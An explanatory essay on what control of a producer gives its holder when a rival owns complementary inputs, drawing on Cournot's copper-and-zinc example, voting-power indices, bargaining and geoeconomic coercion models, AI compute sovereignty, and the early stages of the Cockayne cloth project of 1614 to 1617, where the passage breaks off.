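# Whether controlling a producer gives control of a trade when a rival holds the complementary inputs

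## The question, and four meanings of control

Brass is an alloy of copper and zinc. Suppose one company owns all the copper, a rival owns all the zinc, and neither metal has any use except in brass. What does the copper owner control? The French mathematician Augustin Cournot set up this case in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* in 1838 to find out how the two owners would divide the profit. He called the hypothesis fictitious, since both metals have other uses, but it is common for a state or company to gain control of the producer of something essential to a trade while an opponent holds the other things the trade needs, such as ships, finishing works, buyers, software or trained staff.

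People often describe a party in that position as controlling the trade. Sometimes it does, but sometimes it can only stop the trade, collect some of the money, or slow an opponent down for a few years. A government that buys a mine or bans an export may discover only afterwards which of these powers it has.

### Producers, complements and rivals

The producer is the firm, mine, plant or industry that makes an input and is under someone's control, here the copper mine. The dependent trade is the downstream business or capability that needs the producer's output, here brassmaking. A complement is another input that the trade needs together with that output, such as zinc, fuel, the furnace and the people who know how to work it. Zinc is a strict complement, meaning that without it the copper is worth nothing to the brass trade. A substitute is anything that can replace an input, perhaps at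 a higher cost or after a delay. The rival is the party that holds the complements and has its own reasons to resist the copper owner.

Here, a rival is the owner of a complementary input, not an ordinary competitor. When a copper mine closes, competing copper mines sell more, but if the owner of either copper or zinc closes, the other sells nothing. Cournot discussed the two relations in separate chapters and warned readers not to confuse them. The distinction still matters because a company that buys every other copper mine eliminates its competitors but needs zinc just as much as before.

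Whether a complement is strict depends on the trade and on how long the trade can wait. Copper mixed with tin instead of zinc gives bronze, which suits a bell-founder but not a trumpet maker. A trade that can wait five years might get its zinc from a new mine. In reality, copper also goes into wire, so its owner has an outside option, meaning whatever it can still get without dealing with the other side. Cournot wrote out the equations for metals with other uses but found them too complicated to yield general conclusions. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces a similar idea through older scholarship on trade between pairs of states: a state is exposed to pressure when it relies on another for a good and has no substitute supplier.

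### To deny, to direct, to profit, to delay

The word "control" can mean four different powers. The power to deny is the ability to stop or shrink the trade by withholding an input. The power to direct is the ability to make the trade run and to decide whom it serves and on what terms. The power to profit is the ability to take a share of what the trade earns. The power to delay is the ability to hold a rival back until the rival finds or builds a substitute.

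The copper owner and the zinc owner can each deny, because brass needs both metals, but neither can direct. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, by the sociologist James Coleman (1968), drew this distinction for voting bodies, separating the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* (Leech 2002) sets out Coleman's method, which starts by listing every way the members could vote. A member's power to prevent is the share of successful votes that would fail if that member withdrew, and the power to initiate is the share of failed votes that would succeed if that member joined.

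The two metal owners are like a committee of two that can act only if both agree. Each can be willing or unwilling, which gives four combinations, only one of which yields brass. The copper owner can stop production in that case by withdrawing, so its power to prevent is total. Of the three combinations that yield no brass, the copper owner can change the outcome in only one, where the zinc owner is already willing. Its power to initiate is therefore one in three. If the trade had five strict complements, each held by a different owner, each owner would still have a complete veto, but its power to initiate would drop to one in 31. The count treats all combinations as equally likely, so it describes the rules of the situation rather than how the owners behave. A zinc owner with debts to pay is more likely to be willing than one at war with the copper owner.

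Leech points out that being able to block every decision does not make a member a dictator. The example is the United States, which the International Monetary Fund's voting system guarantees a veto over certain important decisions but not the ability to pass them. A fire alarm is the reverse case, since anyone in the building can set it off but hardly anyone can prevent that. Property law has the same distinction between blocking and acting. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, an article on the transition from communism, defines an anticommons as a situation in which several owners can each exclude the others from a scarce resource and none has an effective privilege of using it. The resource is then likely to go unused, as in the article's example of Moscow shopfronts that stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods.

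To turn its veto into command of the brass trade, the copper owner needs zinc or a substitute. It can buy or seize the zinc mine, or pay the zinc owner to cooperate, but it would have to bargain over the payment because the zinc owner also has a veto. Without zinc or a substitute, the copper owner can only restrict the trade. It can refuse copper to a brass works, but it cannot start up a works that the zinc owner refuses to supply.

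Profit is a separate matter. Leech cites two other voting theorists, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who distinguish power as influence over what happens from power as a share in a prize. Coleman thought that collective decisions seldom come with spoils to divide, but a trade nearly always does, so it involves both kinds of power, and they need not match. A complete veto may bring in half the profit, as it does on Cournot's assumptions, or much less if the other side can walk away more easily. Using a veto can also reduce profit. Copper that stays in the warehouse earns nothing, so an owner that lives on its sales may be unable to keep up a veto for more than a few weeks. A state with a strategic aim and a full treasury can hold out longer.

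Denial becomes delay when the rival can replace the missing input. The value of the delay depends on how long replacement takes and what the controller does in the meantime. A ten-year lead may decide the contest if the technology matures in five years, but a two-year lead may have no lasting effect if the controller doesn't use it. Cutting off supply can also shorten the delay, because a customer whose supply has stopped has a strong reason to pay for a new mine, while one whose supply is merely expensive may put up with the price.

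Much recent writing on economic coercion is about denial. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can withhold access. Farrell and Newman argue that commercial networks tend to gather around a few heavily connected hubs, because size brings efficiency and newcomers join where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can penalise or cut off those who need it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They pair it with a "panopticon effect", the ability to watch what passes through the hub, which can be valuable even to a state that cannot cut anyone off. They exclude goods that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure. The chokepoint effect does not enable the state to make the trade run if the holder of another strict complement refuses.

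### Three ways of controlling a producer

Control of the producer can be divided among different parties. One party may own it, a government may have legal authority over the territory where it is located, and someone else may control a part, material or service that it needs to keep working.

A copper smelter stands in Arland. A company in Borland owns every share in it. Its furnaces run on electrodes that only one firm, in Corland, knows how to make. The owner in Borland appoints the managers, takes the dividends and may sell the business. One day it orders a shipment to a brass works abroad, and Arland's customs officers hold the metal at the port. The owner answers by cutting off the smelter's credit. Arland then seizes the plant, and with it the buildings, the workforce and the copper in the yard. Corland, which sides with Borland, stops exporting electrodes. Nothing happens that day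 or that month, but when the last electrodes wear out the furnaces go cold. All three countries have by now interrupted the supply of copper, and none of them can keep it flowing alone. Nobody has yet obtained any zinc. (Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker under Chinese ownership, became the object of a real dispute along these lines in 2025.)

Legal authority is the hardest of the three to determine, because more than one state can claim it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study of data centres, describes two principles of international law that apply here. Under the territorial principle a state may regulate conduct on its own soil, and under the nationality principle it may regulate its own people and companies even when they act abroad. Borland's government could therefore issue orders to the smelter's owner about a plant that Arland also regulates.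 Richardson and colleagues stress that such a claim is not yet control. Whether it becomes control depends on the state's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. It is useful to keep the word "jurisdiction" for the territory, persons and goods that a state's law can reach in practice.

A government with a long reach also needs authority under domestic law to issue the orders it wants. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States could make the companies at the hubs of the internet hand over information, but lacked the domestic institutions needed to make them exclude other countries. In financial messaging, the United States, acting with its allies, could both obtain information and have other countries excluded.

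### Why the question has returned with AI

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor carrying electronic circuits. AI depends on specialised kinds, including the graphics processing unit, which engineers originally developed to draw images on screens. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly from such chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Large amounts of it are in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and connections. The cloud is compute that companies rent out from their data centres, so a customer in one country may use chips in another.

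A model learns during training, when computers work through a large amount of data and adjust the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model, which means giving it an input, such as a question, and computing the output. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that most AI compute already went into running models, because so many people were using them. Weights and compute are complements, as copper and zinc are, because answering a question takes both chips and weights, whether those weights were trained, copied or stolen.

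An AI capability needs chips, electricity, data, software and skilled people, and one party rarely holds them all. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, give a longer list, from minerals and energy through chips and networks to data, models, talent and governance. They conclude that almost no country can control the whole. In their ranking, the United States leads in every layer except physical inputs such as minerals and energy, and the member states of the European Union lead in every layer except computing hardware. China leads in all of them, but Tanner and colleagues do not consider even the Chinese system fully integrated. A country that leads in a layer may still depend heavily on foreign suppliers in it.

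Some inputs are easier to withhold than others. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that only one user can have at a time, and a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues consider compute the most practical point at which to govern AI, and governments have aimed export controls at it to slow their adversaries' technical progress, using denial to seek delay in the terms defined above.

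In ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researcher Vili Lehdonvirta expects that countries producing compute could gain outsized influence, much like oil producers, because they control access to a critical resource. The comparison is fair about access, but holding either resource does not determine who can run the business built on it, since crude oil also needs refineries, tankers and customers, and a chip needs a power supply, software and engineers.

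Control of the compute itself divides in much the same way as control of the smelter. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory, what nationality the data centres' owners have, and what nationality the chip vendors have. These questions correspond to legal authority over territory, ownership, and control of a needed part. Hawkins and colleagues find that which countries have "compute sovereignty" depends on the question asked. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) also distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Formal rights over data, weights and software establish who may use or license them, but operating an AI system at scale also requires working control of computers, networks and energy.

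How far other inputs can replace chips depends on what the user wants to do. Training one of the most capable models of the day takes thousands of specialised chips, which no amount of data or talent can replace. Sastry and colleagues note, however, that some specialised systems have performed impressively in narrow fields with far less compute, and that better algorithms improve a model's abilities without more investment. A government that wants a narrow military tool may therefore lose little when another state bans the export of advanced chips to it. If it wants to offer a leading model to a hundred million people, the ban limits both the models it can train and the number of answers it can compute each day.

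## What economic theory predicts

In Cournot's brass trade, let p_A be the price of the copper in one unit of brass and p_B the price of the zinc. Suppose that producing the metals and melting them together costs nothing, so brass sells for p_A + p_B. Buyers take Q = 100 − p_A − p_B units a year, which means 100 units if brass is free and none if it costs 100.

If many sellers compete to supply zinc, they drive its price down to its cost, which is zero. The copper owner's income is then p_A × (100 − p_A), which is highest at a price of 50, when the owner sells 50 units and earns 2,500. If one owner holds all the zinc, each owner sets the price that maximizes its own income given the other's price. That price is (100 − p_B)/2 for copper and (100 − p_A)/2 for zinc. Both conditions hold only when each price is 33.3, and each owner then earns 1,111.

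| Who holds the zinc | Price of brass | Units sold | Copper owner earns | Zinc owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One owner | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| One owner, who can replace copper at 20 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| One owner, who refuses to sell | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copper mine is the same in every row, but its value to its owner ranges from 2,500 to nothing. That value depends entirely on who has the zinc and what else that party can do.

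### Two owners, two prices

If separate companies own the copper and the zinc, buyers pay a third more for brass than they would if one company owned both, but the two owners together earn 2,222, less than the 2,500 a single owner would make. When either owner raises its price, it considers the sales it will lose but ignores the sales the other owner will lose. Cournot proved that the price rises further as the number of separately owned components grows. With five components in this example, brass costs 83.3 and each owner earns 278.

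The American engineer Charles Ellet reached the same conclusion in 1839 about canals and railways where different companies owned successive stretches of a line. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) quotes his estimate that dividing a line would raise the toll by a third. Salinger's *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* notes that the 2007 European merger guidelines call a merged firm's incentive to lower its prices the "Cournot effect".

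Cournot assumed that the two owners set their prices at the same time. The economist Francis Edgeworth objected that one of them would go first and anticipate the other's response. If the zinc owner goes first in the example, it charges 50 and the copper owner then charges 25, so the zinc owner earns 1,250 and the copper owner earns 625. Edgeworth did not really believe this version either; according to Linnemer, he thought the outcome of a bargain between two monopolists was indeterminate.

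There is evidence that separate owners of complementary inputs can do better than Cournot expected. *Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads* compares coal shipments on American routes where one railway owned both legs with shipments on routes where two railways owned one leg each. Prices were no higher on the routes with two owners. Both railways gain if they agree on the price a single owner would charge, and they seem to have done so. But American railways can sign contracts with each other and enforce them in court. Two governments on bad terms can do neither, so the railway result may have little bearing on them.

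In the third row of the table, the zinc owner can buy a replacement for copper at 20 a unit, so the copper owner can no longer charge more than 20. The zinc owner then charges 40, buyers take 40 units of brass at 60, and the copper owner earns 800. The replacement has this effect even if nobody ever buys it. It also makes the copper owner's threat to stop supply ineffective. If the copper mine shuts, the zinc owner buys the replacement at 20, still sells 40 units at 60 and still earns 1,600, so only the copper owner loses money.

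If the replacement takes two years to develop, however, an embargo costs each side 1,111 a year during that time, and afterwards the copper owner can earn at most 800. The embargo also more than triples the zinc owner's gain from having a replacement. While copper is on sale at 33.3, a replacement would raise the zinc owner's income from 1,111 to 1,600, a gain of 489. During an embargo, it would raise that income from zero to 1,600.

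### How a hold wears away

Substitutes rarely become available all at once at a known price. Users redesign a product, waste less, or pay someone to reopen an old mine. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 percent.

Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), called the demand for an input "derived", because people want flour mills and ovens only for the sake of bread. Marshall gave four conditions under which the supplier of one input can push up its price and lose little trade, with the plasterers on a building site as the example:

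- Builders have no good substitute for plastering at a moderate price.
- People go on buying houses when houses become dearer.
- Plastering is a small part of the cost of a house, so even a 50 percent rise in plasterers' wages adds little to the total.
- Bricklayers and the other trades have nowhere else to go. When building slackens they accept lower pay, which leaves more money for the plasterers.

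*Elasticity of Demand for Factor Inputs* (St John, 2025) restates the conditions in modern terms, with each making demand for the input less elastic. Cournot had already found the mechanism behind the fourth. If many sellers compete in both the copper and zinc markets, a rise in the cost of producing copper raises the price of brass. People then buy less brass, and the price of zinc falls. A government that restricts copper therefore also hurts zinc sellers, including friendly ones.

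The British economist John Hicks put all four conditions into one formula in *The Theory of Wages* (1932):

λ = [σ(η + e) + κe(η − σ)] / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

The result, λ, is the elasticity of demand for the input, or the percentage by which its sales fall when its price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users replace this input with others. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities of two inputs used when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 percent. It is zero for Cournot's brass because the recipe is fixed. The other symbols are η, the elasticity of demand for the final product; e, the elasticity of supply of the other inputs; and κ, this input's share of total cost.

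If users can buy any amount of the other inputs at the going price, e is very large and the formula simplifies to λ = (1 − κ)σ + κη. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) call this the fundamental law of factor demand. It separates customers lost because they switch to another input from those lost because they stop buying the final product when it costs more.

Suppose an input makes up a tenth of the cost of a product whose own elasticity of demand is 1. In the months after a price rise, users still have their existing machines and contracts, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, might be only 0.1. The elasticity of demand for the input, λ, is then 0.19, and a 10 percent price rise loses the supplier about 2 percent of its sales. Some years later, engineers have approved other materials and σ has reached 1. λ is then also 1, and the same price rise leaves the supplier's revenue roughly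 unchanged. If σ reaches 3, λ is 2.8, and the supplier loses more than a quarter of its sales, even though it still owns everything it owned at the start.

Under the formula, Marshall's point about small shares holds only when η is greater than σ. In other words, a small share protects the supplier only if consumers can give up the product more easily than producers can replace the input.

Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, found an error in Hicks's derivation of the formula. Once it is corrected, Marshall's rule about substitutes no longer holds in every case. A later version of the paper traces the error to the assumption that an input's share of cost stays the same when substitution becomes easier. The figures above rely on the same assumption, so they are a guide only to the direction of change and the effects of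 small price movements.

The symbol e is a bigger limitation in a contest between rivals, because it describes zinc suppliers who offer more when the price rises. The formula does not cover a single owner who refuses to sell to an enemy at any price, because such an owner has no supply curve.

### Splitting the proceeds

When two owners bargain, one way they might divide the gains is by the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each party receives the amount it adds by joining the venture, averaged over all the possible orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

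Suppose copper and zinc are worth 100 together and nothing apart, and each owner gets the average of what their metal adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second. The first metal adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each owner gets 50. Now suppose the zinc owner can earn 60 alone, perhaps by selling zinc for coating steel. Copper still adds nothing if it arrives first, but only 40 if it arrives second, so the copper owner gets 20 and the zinc owner 80. Every additional 10 that the zinc owner can earn without copper takes 5 from the copper owner. An outside option helps the copper owner in the same way. If copper can earn 30 as wire while zinc has no other use, the copper owner gets 65.

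With two rival sources of zinc, there are six possible orders of arrival. The copper owner comes first in two of them and adds nothing. In the other four, it makes production possible and adds 100. Its average is about 67, and each zinc owner gets about 17. If the zinc owners merge, or a government makes them act as one, the copper owner drops back to 50. A rival can therefore weaken a producer indirectly by bringing the sources of the complementary input under single control.

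Real bargains may divide the gains differently from the Shapley value's sharing rule. If the two zinc owners undercut each other, the copper owner could take nearly all of the 100, just as it took all of the 2,500 when zinc sellers competed in Cournot's market. Both approaches favour an owner when the complementary input has many suppliers, but they differ on how large the advantage is.

### Buying the other half

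The obvious remedy for the copper owner is to buy the zinc. Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) gives a reason to expect this. In their model, people first invest money or effort in a venture in ways that no contract can specify in advance, then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Owning an asset means being able to keep others from using it.

Suppose the copper owner could spend 60 on improvements that would make the brass trade worth 100 more. While someone else held the zinc, the copper owner would collect only 50 of the gain, so it would not invest. If it owned both metals and needed nobody else, it would invest and collect the full 100. The former zinc owner would have no less reason to invest than before, because zinc was useless to it without copper. Hart and Moore concluded that strictly complementary assets tend to belong under one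 owner.

The argument for owning strict complements together covers only assets that can be sold. Skills stay with the people who have them, so an owner who buys a zinc works still has to persuade the metallurgists to work there. A sale also needs a willing seller. In the example, the copper and zinc owners each earn 1,111 separately, and a combined business would earn 2,500. The zinc owner will not accept less than 1,111, so the copper owner can gain at most 278 by buying. A state might be willing to pay more than that for the ability to run the trade. A hostile state might refuse to sell to it, which would leave the two complements in separate hands for reasons outside the model.

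If many competing sellers supply zinc, the copper owner may gain nothing by buying the zinc mines. Brass yields only one monopoly profit, and a monopoly of either metal is enough to collect it. The copper owner already earns 2,500 when zinc sells at cost. If it bought every zinc mine, it would still do best by selling 50 units of brass at 50, earning the same 2,500. This "one monopoly profit" argument is associated with the University of Chicago, where the economist Aaron Director taught about vertical integration in what Linnemer describes as an oral tradition.

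The argument implies that a government needs to control only one stage of a trade if the other stages are competitive. Two replies narrow the argument. In *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990), Michael Whinston examined the case where the second good is also sold separately and its producers need a large volume to survive. If the copper owner sells copper only to customers who also take its zinc, other zinc producers lose their sales to brass makers. They may then close, leaving galvanisers, who use zinc without copper, with one supplier. Whinston found that the tactic generally gains the monopolist nothing when every use of zinc also needs copper.

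Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole, in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990), raised a different objection, that a monopolist may be unable to collect its one profit because its customers don't trust it. Suppose the copper owner supplies two brassmakers, zinc is free, and the copper owner would earn the most, 2,500, by selling each brassmaker enough copper for 25 units of brass, priced at 50 a unit. Once the first brassmaker has paid 1,250, the copper owner can earn more by selling the second enough for 37.5 units. The price of brass then falls to 37.5, the second sale brings in 1,406, and the first brassmaker is left with goods worth about 940. A brassmaker who expects this will not pay 1,250, and if both expect it, the copper owner ends up selling each enough for 33.3 units and earns 2,222 in total. It can earn the full 2,500 by owning one brassmaker and refusing to supply the other.

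A government that controls an input has the same difficulty when it promises to ration supply. Once earlier buyers have committed themselves, the government is tempted to sell more, so allies who are asked to pay for scarcity will want some proof that the scarcity will last.

### States as owners

Albert Hirschman applied this kind of reasoning to states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, treat the book as the beginning of the modern study of how governments turn economic strength into influence abroad. Hirschman wrote it in 1941 and 1942 with German pressure on neighbouring countries in mind. He explained power by differences in the size and make-up of countries' trade, and in particular by how well each side could find other buyers and sellers if the trade stopped. Bhattathiripad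 and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, recall that Germany applied this principle in the 1930s by making itself the only market for south-eastern Europe's farm produce and the region's only supplier of industrial goods, while spreading its own purchases over several countries there. Germany's position was that of the copper owner in Shapley's example who has more than one source of zinc.

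Clayton and colleagues give a formula for the harm a state can do by cutting off inputs. The loss to the target, measured as a fall in the logarithm of its output, is

β × 1/(σ − 1) × ln[1/(1 − Ω)]

where Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the inputs in question, σ is again the elasticity of substitution, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how far output grows when all inputs grow. Take a country that spends a tenth of its budget on the threatened inputs, with β at 0.9. If σ is 5, a cut-off reduces output by about 2 percent. At 1.5 the loss is 17 percent, and at 1.1 it is 61 percent. The formula stops at σ = 1, because at or below that level the country cannot produce at all without the missing inputs.

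A larger Ω means a larger loss. This is consistent with Marshall's claim that plasterers were strong because they were a small expense. Marshall considered how high a price a supplier can charge before customers leave, while Clayton and colleagues consider what happens when supply ends altogether. Even then, the share hardly matters for an input that nothing can replace, because a factory that lacks a cheap part stops just as surely as one that lacks an expensive part.

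The same formula shows why chokepoints are valuable but easily weakened. When Ω falls from 95 percent to 85, the logarithm drops from 3.0 to 1.9, but a further fall to 75 percent lowers it only to 1.4. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a target can escape much of the pressure by finding another source for a small part of its needs. They estimate that the coalition around the United States often controls more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that a country uses, and that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. These estimates assume that firms can fully rearrange their purchases, so they describe the medium run, and the damage in the first weeks of a cut-off could be much worse.

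Farrell and Newman traced chokepoints to the growth of networks around a few hubs. Clayton and colleagues also consider how governments prepare for this. A country that expects to be threatened subsidises its own alternative in advance, even an inferior one, so that refusing a demand would hurt it less. A controller that wants to keep its power has reason to sell cheaply, because low prices discourage others from building alternatives. Cournot's copper owner would never charge less than the price that maximises its income, but a state might do so for years, accepting the lost revenue to keep customers dependent. A dominant state can also gain by committing to limits on how it uses its power, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

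A copper owner with no zinc can also obtain the missing complement through coercion if it controls something else that the zinc owner needs, such as its bank. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, call this a joint threat, in which a target that refuses on one matter loses access on several. They cite the American demand that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and other countries. The United States did not directly control the banks, but they complied because their American business was worth more to them than the trade they gave up. Such a threat works only if the target would lose less by complying than by being punished.

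Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested a measure of power in this tradition against the historical record. They define a country's power over another as its capacity to do more harm than it suffers when trade between them stops. Using a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries, they computed both sides' losses for all 3,160 pairs of economies. The larger economy was more powerful in 94 percent of the pairs, mainly because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of its output. But a smaller economy can have more power when it supplies the larger one's inputs. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but it buys mostly fuel and ores from Australia, and each dollar of those purchases lost would reduce activity by 4.6 dollars in South Korea and 1.7 dollars in Australia.

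They then looked at 36 decisions between 1998 and 2022 to start restricting trade in goods. The side that started the restrictions was stronger in 32 of them. In a separate database of sanctions, the side imposing them was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes. The United States and China made 17 of the 36 decisions, and these are a weak test because both countries are stronger than almost everyone else. But the other initiators were also stronger in 16 of their 19 decisions. The four decisions in which the initiator was not stronger all followed a territorial or other political shock.

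This is good evidence that governments have a sense of their own leverage, but not that the leverage worked, because the test records who started but not who got what they wanted. It also measures a complete break in trade between two sides, whereas a state that controls a single mine or factory usually withholds one product. Lists of sanctions can also leave out threats that were never carried out. Veetil (2026), in *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, cites a dataset in which these made up 567 of 1,412 cases. Some of those targets may have given in, and others may have correctly judged that the sender was bluffing.

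### A rival that will take the loss

The owners in Cournot's and Shapley's models want money, so they make a deal whenever one would leave both better off, and they argue only about the split. A rival in a political conflict may count the other side's gain as its own loss. Suppose the zinc owner dislikes a gain of 1 for the copper owner as much as a loss of 3 for itself. It will then reject any division that gives the copper owner more than 25 of the 100. If the copper owner feels the same way about the zinc owner, no division satisfies both, and the metals stay in their warehouses even though a deal would give the owners 100 to share.

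Clayton and colleagues include politics in their model by assuming that the target's government values both consumption and a political choice, such as a vote at the United Nations or its position in a conflict. A weight represents how much the political choice matters to the government. A threat to cut output by 17 percent fails if the government would rather lose 20 percent than concede. But nobody outside that government knows the weight, and in the model it is fixed before the threat is made.

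A threat may itself increase the target's resistance. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) criticises Farrell and Newman for deriving a target's response from its place in the network and leaving out its internal politics. In the paper's own model, the target's government passes outside pressure along until it recognises the source, and then pushes back. This effect is plausible, but the paper supports it only with a simulation and its real size has not been measured. The paper also describes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's argument that hostile states have reasons to sanction each other whatever the odds of success. If so, governments will use denial most often against the opponents least likely to yield to it.

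The sender's own losses matter just as much. Clayton and colleagues point out that a state that stops selling must find other buyers, probably at a lower price, so it may back down from a threat to stop. It may carry out the threat anyway so that other countries will believe the next one. In the brass example, a stoppage costs each owner 1,111 a year. If the copper owner has savings for one year and the zinc owner for three, the zinc owner can outlast the copper owner.

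### Predictions for the cases

These arguments give several predictions that a historical case could contradict:

- Control of a producer is stronger when the complements come from many sources or from allies. The controller can then run the trade and keep most of the profit. If one hostile party holds a strict complement, the controller can stop the trade and do little else.
- Control lasts as long as substitutes are slow to arrive. A cut-off should speed them up, and cheap, steady supply should hold them back, so a controller that uses its power heavily should lose it sooner than one that uses it sparingly.
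- In a stoppage, the side that can bear it longer should get the better terms. What counts is the loss relative to each side's income and reserves, together with how much each cares about the political stake.
- Threats over other business should win the cooperation of firms and allies that hold a complement more often than that of a rival government, which may prefer the loss.

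## English cloth and Dutch dyeing, 1614 to 1617

In the early seventeenth century England's main export was woollen cloth, most of it unfinished. English weavers made broadcloth, a heavy woollen fabric that stayed white until dyers coloured it, and dressers had to raise its nap and shear it smooth. Most exported cloth was finished in the Low Countries, above all in the Dutch Republic, whose merchants resold it across Europe. Shigeki Sakai, in *Cockayne's Project*, puts wool products at 75 percent of English exports and white broadcloth at 72 percent of the cloth exported. London shipped 100,000 cloths (the long pieces in which merchants counted) in 1600 and 127,000 in 1614. England therefore controlled the producer, but the Dutch held the complementary finishing trades and many of the buyers.

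The Merchant Adventurers, a company dominated by London merchants, held a royal monopoly on cloth exports to the Low Countries and much of Germany. *Interlopers and Disorderly Brethren at the Stade Mart* describes it as a "regulated" company, whose members traded with their own money under common rules. They were supposed to sell only in agreed "mart" towns, which by 1601 were Middelburg in the Low Countries and Stade, near Hamburg.

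An old statute forbade the export of undressed cloth, but Tudor governments gave the company licences to ignore it. In 1600 the royal official Julius Caesar noted that only 300 of 56,000 cloths recently exported from London were finished. Elizabeth I's government, at war with Spain and deep in debt, could not afford to lose the export duty on the rest. In 1602 it dropped a rule that 5 percent of the company's exports must be finished cloth.

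Many people in England believed that the Dutch gained more from the cloth trade than the English did. Supporters of finishing the cloth in England reckoned that this would add 50 to 100 percent to its value, and members of the House of Commons in 1614 put the Dutch gain at £700,000 a year. Both figures came from people who wanted to take over the work. The first also measures added value rather than profit, since a finisher had to pay for dyestuffs and wages out of it.

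### The alderman's plan

William Cockayne was an alderman, a senior member of the City of London's government, and a leading figure in the Eastland Company. The company sold finished English cloth around the Baltic, where it was losing ground to Dutch merchants who sold English cloth finished in Holland. In 1602 it asked for permission to export white cloth to the Baltic, but the government refused. Cockayne also lent money to James I, who owed him £6,000 in 1610.

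James had fallen out with Parliament over taxes and wanted income that did not need its consent. A proposal of about 1612, which Sakai thinks was probably Cockayne's, offered him a duty of 5 shillings on every finished cloth exported. This was to bring in £20,000 a year, which required exports of 80,000 finished cloths. Duties on imported dyestuffs were to bring in another £20,000 a year. The promoters later spoke of raising £1 million in capital and selling 50,000 cloths.

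The Privy Council, the king's body of ministers, had doubts. James replaced a sceptical committee with one that included Cockayne and left out the privy councillors. According to Durham's *The Relations of the Crown to Trade under James I*, the government also consulted the trading companies. The East India, Turkey, Spanish and Eastland companies all favoured finishing cloth at home, but none of them stood to lose the white cloth trade. The Merchant Adventurers, who did, objected that English workmanship was not good enough and that foreigners wanted the work for their own people. They said merchants were selling less than a quarter of the cloth already dyed and dressed in England, and warned that "were it not for our white cloths, our coloured would be banished."

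That warning had a recent precedent. In April 1612 Archduke Albert, who ruled the Spanish Netherlands, had banned all English cloth except white, which his own subjects could dye.

In July 1614 James I banned the export of white cloth from 2 November, in *A proclamation against the exportation of clothes, undyed and undressed*. The Merchant Adventurers were slow to surrender their charter, so on 2 December he suspended it with *A Proclamation prohibiting the Merchant Adventurers Charter*. The new traders were supposed to make white exports unnecessary, but the second proclamation disclosed that he had licensed them to export white cloth "in the mean while", for fear of a "stand", or stoppage, in sales.

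James I also tried to withhold the materials for weaving, so that the Dutch could not replace English white cloth with cloth they made from English wool. In September 1614 he issued *A proclamation prohibiting the exportation of sheepe, woolls, wool-fells, and fullers earth*, which covered both the fibre and the clay that cloth-makers used to scour grease out of it. *A proclamation against the transporting of woollen yarne* followed in November.

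The new company received its charter in 1615. By Durham's account, it undertook to export 6,000 dyed and dressed cloths in the first year, 12,000 in the second and 18,000 in the third. Meanwhile it could export 30,000 white cloths a year, five times the number of finished cloths it had promised for the first year. The 5-shilling duty on 6,000 cloths would have come to £1,500.

### How it failed

Dutch merchants who dealt in English cloth asked their parliament, the States General, to retaliate, and from 1 December 1614 it banned imports of cloth finished in England. Durham says the ban covered all English cloth, dressed or undressed, but Sakai says the Dutch still admitted white cloth at first. Sakai's version fits the other evidence better. In February 1616 Francis Bacon, the attorney general, wrote to King James that the Dutch were counting on English white cloth to keep their dyers busy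 until they could weave enough of their own. A ban limited to finished cloth also made more sense for the Dutch, because it protected their finishers while leaving them white cloth to work on.

Before the ban, John Throckmorton had reported from the Dutch Republic that English dyes and dyeing seemed inferior. Cockayne promised to bring in foreign craftsmen to teach better methods, but the new company's finished cloth was poor, and its merchants could not sell it at home either. The cloth was probably also expensive, which Sakai attributes to inexperience.

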